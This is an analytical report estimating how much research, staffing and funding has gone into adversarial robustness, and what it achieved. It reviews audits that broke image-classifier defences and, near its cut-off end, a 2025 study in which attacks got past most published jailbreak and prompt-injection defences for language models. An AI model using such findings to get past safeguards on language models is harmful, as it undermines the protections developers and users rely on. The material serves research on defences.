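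All the AI safety figures use a very broad definition. ETO counts research on making AI systems do what their makers intend "with minimal adverse side effects" once in use. That includes adversarial inputs and examples, but also explainability, bias, fairness and the training of people who use AI. To build the classifier, CSET's staff labelled articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules that roughly reproduced their judgements, used the rules to label a much larger set, and trained the final model on that set. ETO warns that the model makes mistakes and that the totals are estimates.

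Many of the 33,000 adversarial articles are not among the 56,000 safety articles, although one might expect them to be if adversarial examples count as AI safety. ETO counts 8,984 Chinese articles on adversarial machine learning but only 6,772 on AI safety, so at least 2,212 have the adversarial label without the safety label. India has the same pattern, with 3,848 adversarial articles and 2,327 on safety.

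Part of the explanation may be that the adversarial label is too broad, because the word also appears in "generative adversarial networks", a method of producing images by training two networks against each other that has nothing to do with security. The safety label may also be too strict. ETO's definition excludes AI that detects intrusions into computer networks, and a paper is less likely to qualify if it presents better benchmark scores as the main evidence of its value, as many papers on robust image classifiers do.

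The two labels also cover different groups of institutions, so a list of "AI safety" institutions would miss many that study attacks on machine learning. Nine of the ten organisations with the most articles on adversarial machine learning are Chinese, and the tenth is in Singapore. For AI safety, seven of the top ten are American. Chinese organisations lead in adversarial machine learning even though the Almanac leaves out some Chinese work, because it covers only articles with an English title or abstract.

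The number of American papers under the adversarial label fell by 9% between 2019 and 2024, while American AI research as a whole grew by 35%, so the label's share of the country's AI research fell by about a third. If the label includes many papers on generative adversarial networks, the fall may be due more to the declining popularity of those networks than to a decline in robustness research. Even so, these figures don't show that robustness research kept up with the growth of AI in the United States. In China, the number of papers under the label grew almost as fast as AI research overall.

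Research on language models grew far faster. ETO counts more than 130,000 articles on them over the same six years, about four times as many as on adversarial machine learning, and the annual number rose by 886%. Some of these articles cover safety or applications in medicine or law rather than capabilities, so the ratio only roughly indicates relative effort. The adversarial literature is still larger than the literature on some well-known AI topics. ETO counts about 23,000 articles on autonomy, which includes self-driving vehicles and systems of cooperating machines.

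Company research is harder to count. The ten most prolific companies appear on at most 836 of the adversarial articles, or about 2.5%, with Microsoft first at 140. ETO's *Documentation* cautions that companies may not publish their research, or even write it up. This probably matters more for chatbots than for image classifiers, because much of the work on protecting chatbots goes into filters and monitors that developers have reasons to keep secret.

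### Safety papers at the three main conferences

A 2026 classification appears to contradict the picture of a large field. It covers all 55,794 papers that the leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 to 2026, except those from NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model sorted the papers into four classes by title and abstract, and placed 2,328 of them (4.2%) in AI safety.

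The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects. Interpretability came first with 657 papers, followed by alignment training, which tries to instil the behaviour that developers want, with 457. Adversarial robustness had 298, red-teaming 286 and safeguards 199. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and for chatbots it often means looking for jailbreaks. The last three subjects together had 783 papers, a third of the total and more than interpretability.

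The classification must undercount safety papers from the early years. It includes only 9 of any kind from 2019, out of 2,701 papers that the three conferences accepted. It includes 105 from 2020 to 2022 combined, with adversarial robustness as the largest subject. By the middle of 2021, the main cluster that Toner and Acharya identified already had more than 4,000 papers on adversarial examples. Many of those appeared elsewhere, but the three conferences were among the field's main outlets.

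The names of the classes explain most of the difference. The safety class is for "frontier & misalignment" research, which roughly means work on the most advanced systems and on AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. A separate class covers truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI. A paper on making an image classifier resist small pixel changes fits much better under reliability, so most of the image literature probably ended up there. The 298 papers are the robustness papers whose titles and abstracts looked relevant to advanced AI, so they are a poor measure of the size of the whole field.

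The interpretability count will have missed papers in the same way, since much of the older work on explaining image classifiers falls under explainable AI. It would be misleading to compare the 657 interpretability papers with the 16,503 entries on Carlini's list and its continuation, because the two counts are based on different definitions.

The classification shows that most work on advanced systems is recent. The number of safety papers rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024, 744 in 2025 and 999 in 2026, excluding the 2026 NeurIPS papers. About 91% of the total has appeared since the start of 2024. Interpretability overtook adversarial robustness as the largest subject in 2023. The past decade of robustness research is therefore mostly about images, because the literature on chatbots and agents is only a few years old.

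These figures leave out workshop papers, company reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. A model also classified the papers from short abstracts, and the line between safety and reliability is blurry. But occasional misclassifications cannot explain a gap between 105 papers and several thousand.

### Whether image robustness counts as AI safety

ETO's definition and the conference classification give opposite answers to this question, and both have reasonable grounds.

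The case for including image robustness is that preventing dangerous failures, such as a car misreading a road sign because someone has put stickers on it, is safety research in the ordinary sense. Toner and Acharya defined AI safety as technical work to identify and avoid unintended behaviour, and robustness was the clearest and most cohesive of their three areas. People who worry about human extinction have also counted robustness as safety research. Woodside and Hendrycks gave it their highest mark for importance, and FAR.AI fears that AI systems will learn to fool the models that score them, which is a form of adversarial attack.

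The case against counting image papers is that most of them deal with systems that could do little harm. A classifier that mistakes a cat for guacamole has no goals and cannot act on its mistake. Many of the researchers may also have had other aims, such as understanding how networks generalise or improving a benchmark score. Toner and Acharya had similar doubts about reward learning, because much of that work was meant to make robots more responsive to their users. They included reward learning in their count but called it an awkward fit.

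Sorting papers by motive would be hard to do consistently, since abstracts rarely state motives and useful safety methods can come from people who had other goals. It makes more sense to ask whether the image work helps protect systems that could cause serious harm. If adversarial training on photographs had produced methods that stopped jailbreaks, few people would object to calling it safety research. The label therefore depends partly on evidence about whether the methods carry over, which a count of papers can't provide.

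If the complaint is that too few people tried to make machine learning robust, every serious attempt counts, whether or not its authors called it safety research. The label matters when someone compares robustness with other areas of safety, or claims that the safety community in particular ignored it. Someone who thinks image robustness is not safety research can consistently say that safety researchers neglected robustness, but cannot infer from this that hardly anyone worked on it.

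### A defensible range

The combined list of 16,503 papers is the best starting point for a total, because its subject is closest to adversarial robustness and it covers the whole period. The count needs adjusting both up and down. Judging by the August titles, roughly one entry in ten deals with poisoning or backdoors. If that share holds for the whole list, removing those papers would leave about 15,000.

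Figures from 2021 allow a rough estimate that includes papers that never reached arXiv. Toner and Acharya's main cluster had about 4,230 relevant papers that year, while Croce and colleagues put the literature at more than 3,000. Toner and Acharya's broader databases therefore found at most 1.4 times as many. Multiplying the combined list by 1.4 gives about 23,000 papers. This estimate rests on a single comparison made five years ago, and it is probably too high because 3,000 was a minimum.

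Researchers had therefore written an estimated 15,000 to 23,000 papers on adversarial robustness by September 2026. ETO's figure of 33,000 is higher even though it covers only six years, but it doesn't match ETO's own safety figures, which is a reason not to count all of those articles as robustness research. Even 23,000 papers is a small number compared with the 1.84 million AI articles from 2019 to 2024.

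Adversarial robustness is one of the largest literatures related to AI safety if work on image classifiers is included. It was then probably the largest of the three areas that Toner and Acharya compared in 2021, though nobody has repeated their comparison since chatbots changed the field. If only work on advanced AI is included, adversarial robustness is still one of the largest when grouped with red-teaming and safeguards, but on its own it ranks third, well behind interpretability and alignment training. Adversarial robustness work on advanced AI was not one of the largest literatures before 2023, when the three main conferences accepted fewer than fifty safety papers a year across all subjects.

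## How many researchers and how much money

Nobody has published a total for how many people have worked on adversarial robustness or how much money has been spent on it. Public figures cover only parts of the effort, such as estimates of the staff at AI safety organisations, lines in US military budgets and a few grants. A rough estimate based on the number of papers is that between 11,000 and 58,000 people have helped write at least one paper on the subject, and that the work has cost between $600 million and $7 billion since 2013. The ranges are wide because they depend on guesses about how much time and money a typical paper takes. Even the low estimates are large by the standards of AI safety, though the companies that build the leading models have budgets far larger than the highest cost estimate.

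### Staff at AI safety organisations

Organisations that work on AI safety had roughly 600 full-time-equivalent technical staff in 2025, about twice as many as in 2022. The figure is the sum of estimates for about 70 organisations, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles, published work and a good deal of intuition.

This total has no separate category for robustness. Most robustness work falls under a miscellaneous category of about 200 people, some of whom study other topics, such as how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. AI security companies add about 20 people. Some of the people under "LLM safety" also study jailbreaks, but probably no more than two or three hundred of the 600 work mainly on robustness.

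Three hundred people could not have written this literature, because Carlini's list grows by about 240 papers a month and each person would have to produce nearly ten a year. Most of the researchers must work elsewhere, chiefly at universities, for employers they would not call AI safety organisations. The total of 600 includes only one technical group in China, ten people at Peking University, although Chinese organisations publish the most on adversarial machine learning.

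The total is probably too low even for the organisations it covers. It includes 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, but one of the group's members counts about 18. Estimates for earlier years have also changed. The figure for 2016 was fewer than 50 people in the 2022 version and more than 100 in the 2025 version, partly because the later version covers more organisations and partly because it assumes that each organisation has always been its present size. That assumption makes the field's past growth look slower than it was.

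### Company teams

The same total includes 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. It would be far higher if it included everyone who trains models to behave as their developers want. In *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), the consultancy Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense" do this work, mostly on the teams that adjust a model after its main training. These teams contribute to robustness against jailbreaks by teaching models to refuse dangerous requests, but they also teach models to follow ordinary instructions and give useful answers, which has little to do with attackers.

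Teams that work specifically on attacks are harder to count. OpenAI has a robustness team, one of six in its Safety Systems group. The review names 15 researchers who work on the filters and monitors that companies put around their models, but only as examples. Arb Research also leaves out computer security, so an engineer who protects an AI agent from prompt injection as part of a company's ordinary security work would not appear, however much that work improves robustness. The public evidence is consistent with the leading companies employing anywhere from several dozen to several hundred people on robustness.

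### DARPA's programme, year by year

The best-documented spending comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. In 2019 it began the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme to develop defences for machine learning systems and better ways to test them. DARPA justified the programme in its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) by saying that attacks had become sophisticated and varied and that defences had not kept up.

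DARPA thought the field lacked good defences rather than researchers overall. Its programme page, *GARD*, describes a "rapidly proliferating field" in which attacks grew more complex, needed less knowledge of the target and did better against countermeasures. In budget documents for the programme's last years, quoted in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, DARPA attributed the brittleness of existing defences to "a focus on individual attack methods" and weak testing. Carlini and colleagues had found similar faults in academic defences.

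| Fiscal year | GARD funding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $6.1 million | DARPA's budget for the current year |
| 2020 | $17.2 million | request |
| 2021–2023 | $30–60 million | assumption of $10–20 million a year |
| 2024 | $10 million | request |
| 2025 | none | request |
| Total | $63–93 million | estimate |

The assumed funding for the middle years ranges from the 2024 request to slightly more than the 2020 request. Requests can also differ from what an agency receives. In 2018, the part of DARPA's budget that later paid for GARD was 7% below the original request. DARPA had planned GARD as a four-year programme, so the absence of money for 2025 does not mean that it gave up on the problem early. DefenseScoop reports that the agency was already passing tools to the Pentagon office responsible for adopting AI. It had also released open-source versions, and had developed some of the underlying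 algorithms with researchers at Google.

The size of one award provides a check on the estimated total. UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks* describes a $3.1 million project at the University of Maryland to build defences that hold up in tests and come with proofs, and to improve the theory of why systems are vulnerable. DARPA selected 17 organisations for GARD, according to Slashdot's *DARPA is Pouring Millions Into a New AI Defense Program*, which reproduces a report from Protocol, a news site. If each received $3.1 million, the awards would come to about $53 million. That is somewhat below the estimated total, as one would expect if the programme had other costs or if larger teams received more. Intel, which led a team with Georgia Tech, described its four-year contract only as "multimillion-dollar".

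GARD was a fairly large programme for DARPA. DARPA's page on *AI Next*, a campaign it began in 2018, mentions more than $2 billion for some 50 programmes, an average of about $40 million each. GARD's estimated total is roughly twice that average.

Adversarial robustness still received less money than some neighbouring subjects. According to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019), the agency requested $26.1 million for explainable AI in 2020, one and a half times as much as for GARD. The explainable AI programme was older, however, and had received $17.4 million two years before. DARPA also requested $25.6 million for Assured Autonomy, which seeks safety guarantees for autonomous machines that learn. DARPA thus sought more money for explainable AI than for robustness, whereas Toner and Acharya found more research papers on robustness than on interpretability. In conventional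 computer security, DARPA planned to spend $258.9 million on its main applied project in 2020, 15 times as much as on GARD.

### Other public and private money

A complete count of public money would include several programmes besides GARD. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded TrojAI, which looked for ways to detect backdoors in trained models. DARPA has since started SABER, which concerns attacks on military AI. The National Science Foundation has a grant programme for safe learning-enabled systems, to which Open Philanthropy contributed. The British government pays for AISI's tests of leading models and for some outside research, and the EU supports academic work on secure AI.

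The US government requested $1.8 billion for AI research and development in fiscal 2023, according to GovWin's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2022). If that money had been divided in proportion to published articles, adversarial machine learning, with 1.8% of AI articles, would have received $32 million. GARD alone, at an assumed $10–20 million a year, would have supplied between a third and two thirds of that. With TrojAI and the National Science Foundation's grants included, the field's share of federal AI funding was probably fairly close to its share of papers.

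More general programmes may also have paid for some robustness research. In the year that GARD's budget fell to zero, the White House requested a further $310 million for AI Forward, a DARPA initiative on trustworthy AI. DefenseScoop reports that the initiative's stated aims include technology that "operates reliably", but it covers far more than resistance to attack, so only part of the sum should count towards robustness.

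Philanthropic funding has been smaller. In 2025, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered $40 million for a set of research areas, five of them in adversarial machine learning. If the money had been split evenly among all the areas, those five would have received about $9.5 million, slightly less than the Pentagon requested for the last year of GARD. The real amount may have been higher, because the funder favoured most of the five, but it also depended on who applied.

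Companies and foundations also support research through the AI Safety Fund, and several companies pay bounties to outsiders who find jailbreaks or sponsor contests with cash prizes. Unlike research grants, these bounties and prizes pay for working attacks, which a company can use to improve its filters without anyone writing a paper. The rough calculation that follows starts from papers, so it leaves out most of this spending, as well as the salaries of company staff who do not publish.

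### What the number of papers implies

The number of people who have written about robustness depends on three quantities:

$$\text{people} = \frac{\text{papers} \times \text{authors per paper}}{\text{papers per author}}$$

Suppose there are 15,000 papers with three authors each. Their title pages list 45,000 names, many of them repeated. If the average author wrote four of the papers, there are 11,250 authors.

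The cost depends on how much working time a paper takes and how much a year of that time costs, including salary, supervision, overheads and computing. Every input in this table except the number of papers is an assumption, so the results are rough estimates, not based on any published total.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Papers by September 2026 | 15,000 | 23,000 |
| Authors per paper | 3 | 5 |
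| Papers per author | 4 | 2 |
| **People who have written at least one paper** | **11,250** | **57,500** |
| Years of work per paper | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| **Total years of work** | **7,500** | **34,500** |
| Cost per year of work | $80,000 | $200,000 |
| **Total cost** | **$600 million** | **$6.9 billion** |

Each extreme combines several assumptions that push the estimate in the same direction, so the truth probably lies well inside the range. The geometric mean of the extremes, a natural midpoint for estimates made by multiplication, is about 25,000 people and $2 billion. For comparison, the US government requested nearly that much money for all AI research in fiscal 2023 alone.

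The cost estimate depends most on how long a paper is assumed to take, which differs threefold between the cases. A student can test a small variation on a known attack in a few months, whereas a new certified defence may occupy several people for a year. The $3.1 million Maryland award gives a rough check on these assumptions. It would pay for 78 papers at the low case's $40,000 per paper, or ten at the high case's $300,000. Ten papers is plausible for one project over about four years, but 78 would be remarkable, so the low case looks too cheap for research of that kind.

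But the Maryland project may be a poor guide to costs in other countries. Chinese organisations contributed to more than a quarter of the articles that ETO classifies as adversarial machine learning, and Indian ones to about an eighth. A doctoral student in either country usually costs much less than one in the United States. If the average year of work cost $30,000, the low estimate would fall from $600 million to $225 million. Years of work are therefore a better measure than money for comparing countries.

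Dividing the years of work by the number of people gives an average of only seven or eight months on robustness per author in both cases. Many were presumably students who wrote one or two papers and moved on, while a much smaller group stayed for years. A headcount in the tens of thousands therefore exaggerates the number of specialists, even if every input is exact.

At the current pace, researchers write about 2,600 to 4,000 papers on robustness a year, with the same allowances for irrelevant entries and for papers that never reach Carlini's list. By the same method, that corresponds to 1,300 to 6,000 full-time equivalents and an annual cost of $100 million to $1.2 billion. Even 1,300 is more than twice the technical staff of all the AI safety organisations in 2025. Counting only those organisations makes the robustness effort look tiny because it leaves out nearly everyone who works on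 it.

### Compared with work on capabilities

OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. At the estimated growth rate of 21% a year, the technical staff of AI safety organisations slightly more than doubled over the same period. That rate is probably too low, because it comes from the version of the count that assumes young organisations have always been their present size, but no plausible correction would make the increase tenfold.

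Robustness research has a workforce comparable in size to OpenAI's. Its 1,300 to 6,000 full-time equivalents are about 40% to 200% of the 3,000 people OpenAI employed in 2025, many of whom sell or support products and have no part in making models more capable. The difference in spending is much larger. If each OpenAI employee cost $200,000 a year, the highest rate in the table, the company's annual payroll would be $600 million, as much as the low estimate for the whole robustness literature since 2013. The real payroll is likely to be higher, and OpenAI also pays for the computing that trains and runs its models, usually a frontier lab's largest expense.

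Several companies now spend on this scale or above it. If the leading labs together spent $20 billion a year, which is probably too low, they would outspend robustness research by about 17 to 1 under the high estimate of robustness spending and nearly 200 to 1 under the low one. Some of the labs' money pays for serving customers and some for safeguards, so these ratios do not compare capabilities research alone with robustness research. Still, the complaint that robustness is relatively neglected holds even under generous assumptions about the size of the robustness effort.

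How much the ratio matters depends on the kind of research. Experiments on CIFAR-10 need little computing power, so a university group can train, attack and retrain a classifier many times. Billions more in funding would not have changed that work very much. Experiments on large language models need more computing power, so the shortage that Woodside and Hendrycks noticed among academics limits this research. A researcher who can only send prompts to a company's model cannot retrain it to test a new defence.

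The papers on advanced AI also took much less work than the total suggests. If each took between half a year and a year and a half, the 783 safety papers on adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards from the three main conferences took about 400 to 1,200 years of work and, at the rates in the table, cost between $31 million and $235 million. These figures leave out papers published elsewhere and companies' unpublished work, which may be a large part of the work on safeguards. Still, even $235 million would cover OpenAI's payroll for less than five months, at $200,000 per employee per year.

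## What the work on image classifiers achieved

Before 2023 nearly all of this effort went into image classifiers, so the results on images are the best test of what it achieved. The best defence of 2017 classified about 44% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack, with the usual limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel. The leader on the RobustBench ranking now classifies 74% correctly. Nearly all of the gain came from one method, adversarial training. Two audits, in 2018 and 2020, showed that many of the other defences accepted at leading conferences did little or nothing.

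### The two audits

The earlier audit, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), covered the nine defences at that year's ICLR conference that claimed, without a proof, to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. The auditors attacked each defence within the limits its designers had set. Seven of the nine relied on obstructing the attack's search, which left the underlying weakness in place. The auditors broke six of those seven completely, and their attack on the other succeeded 45% of the time.

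The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training. The network of Mądry and colleagues still labelled 47% of the attacked pictures correctly. The claims for the other defence were much weaker, about 15% accuracy at half the usual limit on changes to the picture, and they were correct.

Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) attacked thirteen recent defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, each built on a different idea, and broke them all. It found that most added no robustness. The designers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked, and the designers of the thirteenth did not reply.

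The 2018 audit is the better guide to how often defences failed, because it covered every paper of a certain kind at one conference. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences for variety, so the fact that all thirteen failed does not give a failure rate for the whole literature. But they reported on every defence they initially selected, not only the ones they broke. Carlini took part in both audits, so they are not fully independent, though both teams published their code so that anyone could check it.

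### Why the original tests were wrong

Attacks alter an image by following the gradient, which measures how the network's error would change if each pixel changed slightly. The flawed defences made that gradient unreliable in several ways.

One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to the value usually leaves the row unchanged, so the attack has no slope to follow. Athalye and colleagues ran the defended network as normal but calculated the slope from a smooth approximation of the encoding. Their attack cut accuracy from the 50% the designers had reported to zero for the encoding alone, and from 80% to 30% for the encoding combined with adversarial training. The 30% is well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding, because the network had trained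 against an attack too weak to make it much more robust.

Random defences make the slope unreliable in another way. One resized each picture and padded its edges at random before classifying it, so the slope came out differently every time. Its designers called an attack that accounted for many of the random patterns "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the slope over random patterns, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. Other defences redrew the picture through a long chain of calculations, which made the slope shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. The auditors reduced the accuracy of one of these from a reported 46% to 9%.

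Designers could have spotted most of these failures, because a broken attack gives results that make no sense. An attack that takes many steps can do anything a one-step attack can, so it should not do worse. An attacker who knows the network should do at least as well as one who does not. If the attacker may change the picture without limit, accuracy should fall to zero. The defence that Carlini showed to alignment researchers had failed a check of this sort, because its accuracy rose to 100% under attack.

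By 2020 designers were making subtler mistakes when they tested their defences. Most now tried adaptive attacks, but many reused one that had beaten an earlier defence without reworking it for their own. Others had the attack maximize a quantity that did not track whether the network misclassified the image, so the attack could fail even if it found the maximum. Tramèr and colleagues broke these defences with existing techniques. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' own, and some worked by ignoring most of a complicated defence and targeting the one or two parts that mattered.

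### What had improved by 2020

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defence papers that included an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Designers also shared their code more often. Only four of the nine defences in the 2018 audit had complete public code, but the designers of all thirteen in the later audit published theirs or supplied it on request.

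Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, had expected the answer to be "undeniably" but could not give one. Carlini considered it a big improvement that ten of the thirteen teams had seriously tried to break their own work, but worried that the defences still failed in the old way. Every one merely obstructed the attack, although the papers now argued at length that they did not.

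Carlini gave several reasons why such papers kept getting through. Testing a defence properly is hard, particularly for people with no background in security. Each of the three conferences received fifty to a hundred defences at a time, more than the qualified reviewers could handle. Someone who has spent six months on a defence has little reason to attack it in earnest, since breaking it would leave them with nothing to publish. Reviewers also tended to reject papers that claimed a modest gain under a narrow threat model, which pushed authors to make sweeping claims that were usually false.

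This is evidence that the field had enough people proposing defences but too few who could check them. The problem remains, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a "persistent cycle" in which researchers propose defences and others break them.

### Robust accuracy since 2017

RobustBench records the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced for each network on its CIFAR-10 list. The ImageNet row comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) and reflects only the ranking's standard set of attacks.

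| Year | What was new | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| | Ordinary training, no defence | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| 2017 | Multi-step adversarial training | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Larger network and extra photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.7% | 73.7% |
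| 2024 | ImageNet, limit of 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

Robust accuracy rose by 22 points between 2017 and late 2020, then by less than one point over the next two years, which fits Carlini's remark that scores levelled off after 2020. In 2023 researchers began training on tens of millions of pictures from better image generators, and the record rose by another seven points by 2024.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) holds first place in the ranking. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026, and Bunzel noted in July that the newest network on RobustBench dated from 2024. The ranking does not include every result. In 2025, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues) reported 75.0% on CIFAR-10 with a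 different type of network, also trained on synthetic images. For ImageNet, *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reports 71.5%, but its abstract gives no pixel limit, so the figure may not be comparable with the one in the table.

CIFAR-10 is also an easy test. On CIFAR-100, which has similar tiny pictures but a hundred categories, the best network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 42.7% and labels only 75% of unaltered pictures correctly.

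Defending a network against attacks makes it less accurate on ordinary pictures. Papers seldom report this loss because they compare new defences only with earlier ones. Bunzel calculated it for 186 networks on RobustBench. Their accuracy on ordinary pictures was on average 7.6 points below that of undefended networks with the same or a similar design on CIFAR-10, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. Half of these comparisons used a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one, but the exact matches alone still show gaps of 8 to 14 points on the three collections. A company that rarely faces attackers could reasonably decide that the protection isn't worth the lost accuracy.

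### Proofs and their price

Certified defences avoid the cycle of defence and attack, because a valid proof also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. Athalye and colleagues left two such defences out of their audit for this reason. So far, the proofs have either covered only small changes to an image or come with a heavy loss of accuracy.

One way to prove that a network is robust is to track the full range of permitted pixel values through it, layer by layer, and check that it gives the correct label everywhere in that range. RobustBench lists one network trained to make such proofs possible. The proofs cover 32.2% of the test pictures, and the strongest attack leaves 32.6% correctly labelled, so the true robust accuracy lies between those figures. The robust accuracy of every other network on the list is much less certain. But this network labels only 45% of unaltered pictures correctly,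 less than half the leader's score.

Randomised smoothing works with networks of any size, because its proof does not depend on what happens inside them. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, has the network label them all and takes the most common label as the answer. A small deliberate change shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a clear majority. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label gets a share p of the votes, with p above one half, no alteration smaller than

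$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. The function Φ⁻¹ comes from the normal distribution and grows as the majority becomes more lopsided. It is 0 for a share of 50% and 1.28 for 90%.

The size of an alteration here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. If σ is 0.5, which is already heavy noise, and 90% of the copies get the same label, the guarantee covers alterations up to a size of 0.64. An attacker who shifts all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 makes an alteration of size 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. For the guarantee to cover that alteration with the same noise, the network would have to give the same label to about 99.97% of the copies. More noise extends the guarantee but makes the picture harder to recognise.

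The defender has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. The method may also need thousands of runs of the network for each picture, where an ordinary classifier needs one.

A proof also does not cover changes to an image that exceed the limit it assumes. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes the Shadow Attack, which Ghiasi and colleagues designed to defeat certified defences. The attack makes larger changes that still look natural, and the defence then certifies the wrong label. The mathematics remains correct, but a user who trusted the certificate would be misled. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines proofs, scalability and practical robustness against the attacks that deployed systems face.

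### Better tests

The field's testing methods have lasted better than most of its defences. Athalye and colleagues ended their audit with rules for proposing a defence, and several of these rules had appeared in earlier work. They asked researchers to state a threat model, test against an adaptive attack, and make claims precise enough for others to refute. They also asked researchers not to limit how much computing the attacker may use, because a network that takes ten seconds to attack successfully is no more robust than one that takes one second.

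Another of their rules is that a picture should count as robust only if it survives every attack tested, because a real attacker could try them all. Suppose one attack fools pictures 1 to 30 in a set of 100 and another fools pictures 31 to 60. Each attack on its own suggests a robust accuracy of 70%, but the correct figure is 40%.

AutoAttack, the set of four attacks behind the RobustBench scores, applies this rule automatically and needs no tuning by the user. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) calls it the current standard tool. RobustBench also restricts networks that give random answers or run their own search while classifying a picture, which keeps out many defences of the kinds the 2018 audit broke.

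With those restrictions, the automatic test has been fairly dependable. Of the 98 defended networks on the CIFAR-10 list, only five have a recorded score more than a fifth of a point below their AutoAttack result. The count is low partly because few people have tried a specially designed attack on most of the others.

The exceptions show why a standard test is not enough. In 2024 researchers added a component called MeanSparse to the leading network, and its AutoAttack score rose from 73.7% to 75.3%. An attack adapted to MeanSparse, using the smooth-approximation technique from the 2018 audit, lowered the score to 73.1%, slightly below the original network's. An earlier addition to a different network seemed to raise its robust accuracy from 66.6% to 71.3%, but a better attack reduced it to 64.2%. Bunzel, who ranks networks by AutoAttack alone, puts the MeanSparse network first on CIFAR-10.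 The ImageNet figure in the table is also for a network with MeanSparse, so it may be too high.

Tramèr and colleagues had warned about this when they argued that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks. A standard suite of attacks finds careless mistakes with little effort, but it cannot establish that a new kind of defense is robust.

### Slow progress on a problem with no earlier solution

Progress was arguably slow for a problem as simple as CIFAR-10, which ordinary networks have all but solved. After seven years of work on the 2017 method, an attacker can still make the best defended network misclassify more than a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right. Bartoldson and colleagues, who built that network, call the problem "still unsolved". They trained it with 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. Its robustness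 does not extend far beyond the kind of attack it was trained on. Between 2021 and 2026 the literature grew from roughly 3,000 papers to more than 16,000, while the record on RobustBench rose by about seven points. Most of those papers were not trying to raise the record, but the comparison gives little reason to think the field had too few researchers.

The achievement looks larger when compared with what existed before. An undefended network scores zero under these attacks, and in 2013 nobody knew how to do better. Adversarial training has also withstood the testing that broke rival defences. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% for their network in 2017 and publicly invited others to break it. Years of stronger attacks have lowered that figure by less than two points. The team had reason to expect this, because when they attacked the same picture from 100,000 random starting points, the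 searches ended with nearly equal errors. This suggested that attacks of this type would not find much larger errors. Later networks improved on both clean and attacked pictures, so the gains since 2017 did not come from giving up accuracy on clean pictures.

In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"* (2022), an essay about an influential attack paper, Carlini wrote that in five years researchers had gone from knowing "literally nothing" about what it means for a model to be robust to understanding it, even though solving the problem had proved very hard. That understanding is an achievement, because without it nobody could have told the one defence that worked from the many that did not. But it is much less than Mądry and colleagues hoped for in 2017, when they wrote that their findings "suggest that secure neural networks are within reach".

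A flaw in the test makes the remaining gap look somewhat larger than it is. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the altered pictures that had fooled their network. From this small study, they estimated that people would classify only about 90% of the attacked pictures correctly, since changes within the 8/255 limit can make a horse stop looking like a horse. The leading network is therefore 26 points short of a perfect score but only about 16 points short of human performance. They also estimated that present methods could not close this smaller gap with any practical amount of computing power.

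## What the work on jailbreak defence achieved

Most published defences for language models failed once skilled people seriously tried to break them, much as defences for image classifiers had. The filters that a few companies run around their own products have done better. Experts have usually got past them eventually, but in the best-protected areas this now takes hours or days of work, where it once took minutes.

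People who cite these results often treat three questions as one: whether a determined expert can still jailbreak a model, how much effort that takes, and how much protection varies between developers, kinds of misuse and ways of releasing a model.

### Published defences under serious attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and its attacks got past ten of them more than 90% of the time. The designers of most of the twelve had reported attack success rates near zero. The team came mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and universities, and included Carlini and Tramèr, who had audited image defences in 2020.

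| Type of defence | Name | Success rate of the best attack |
|---|---|---|
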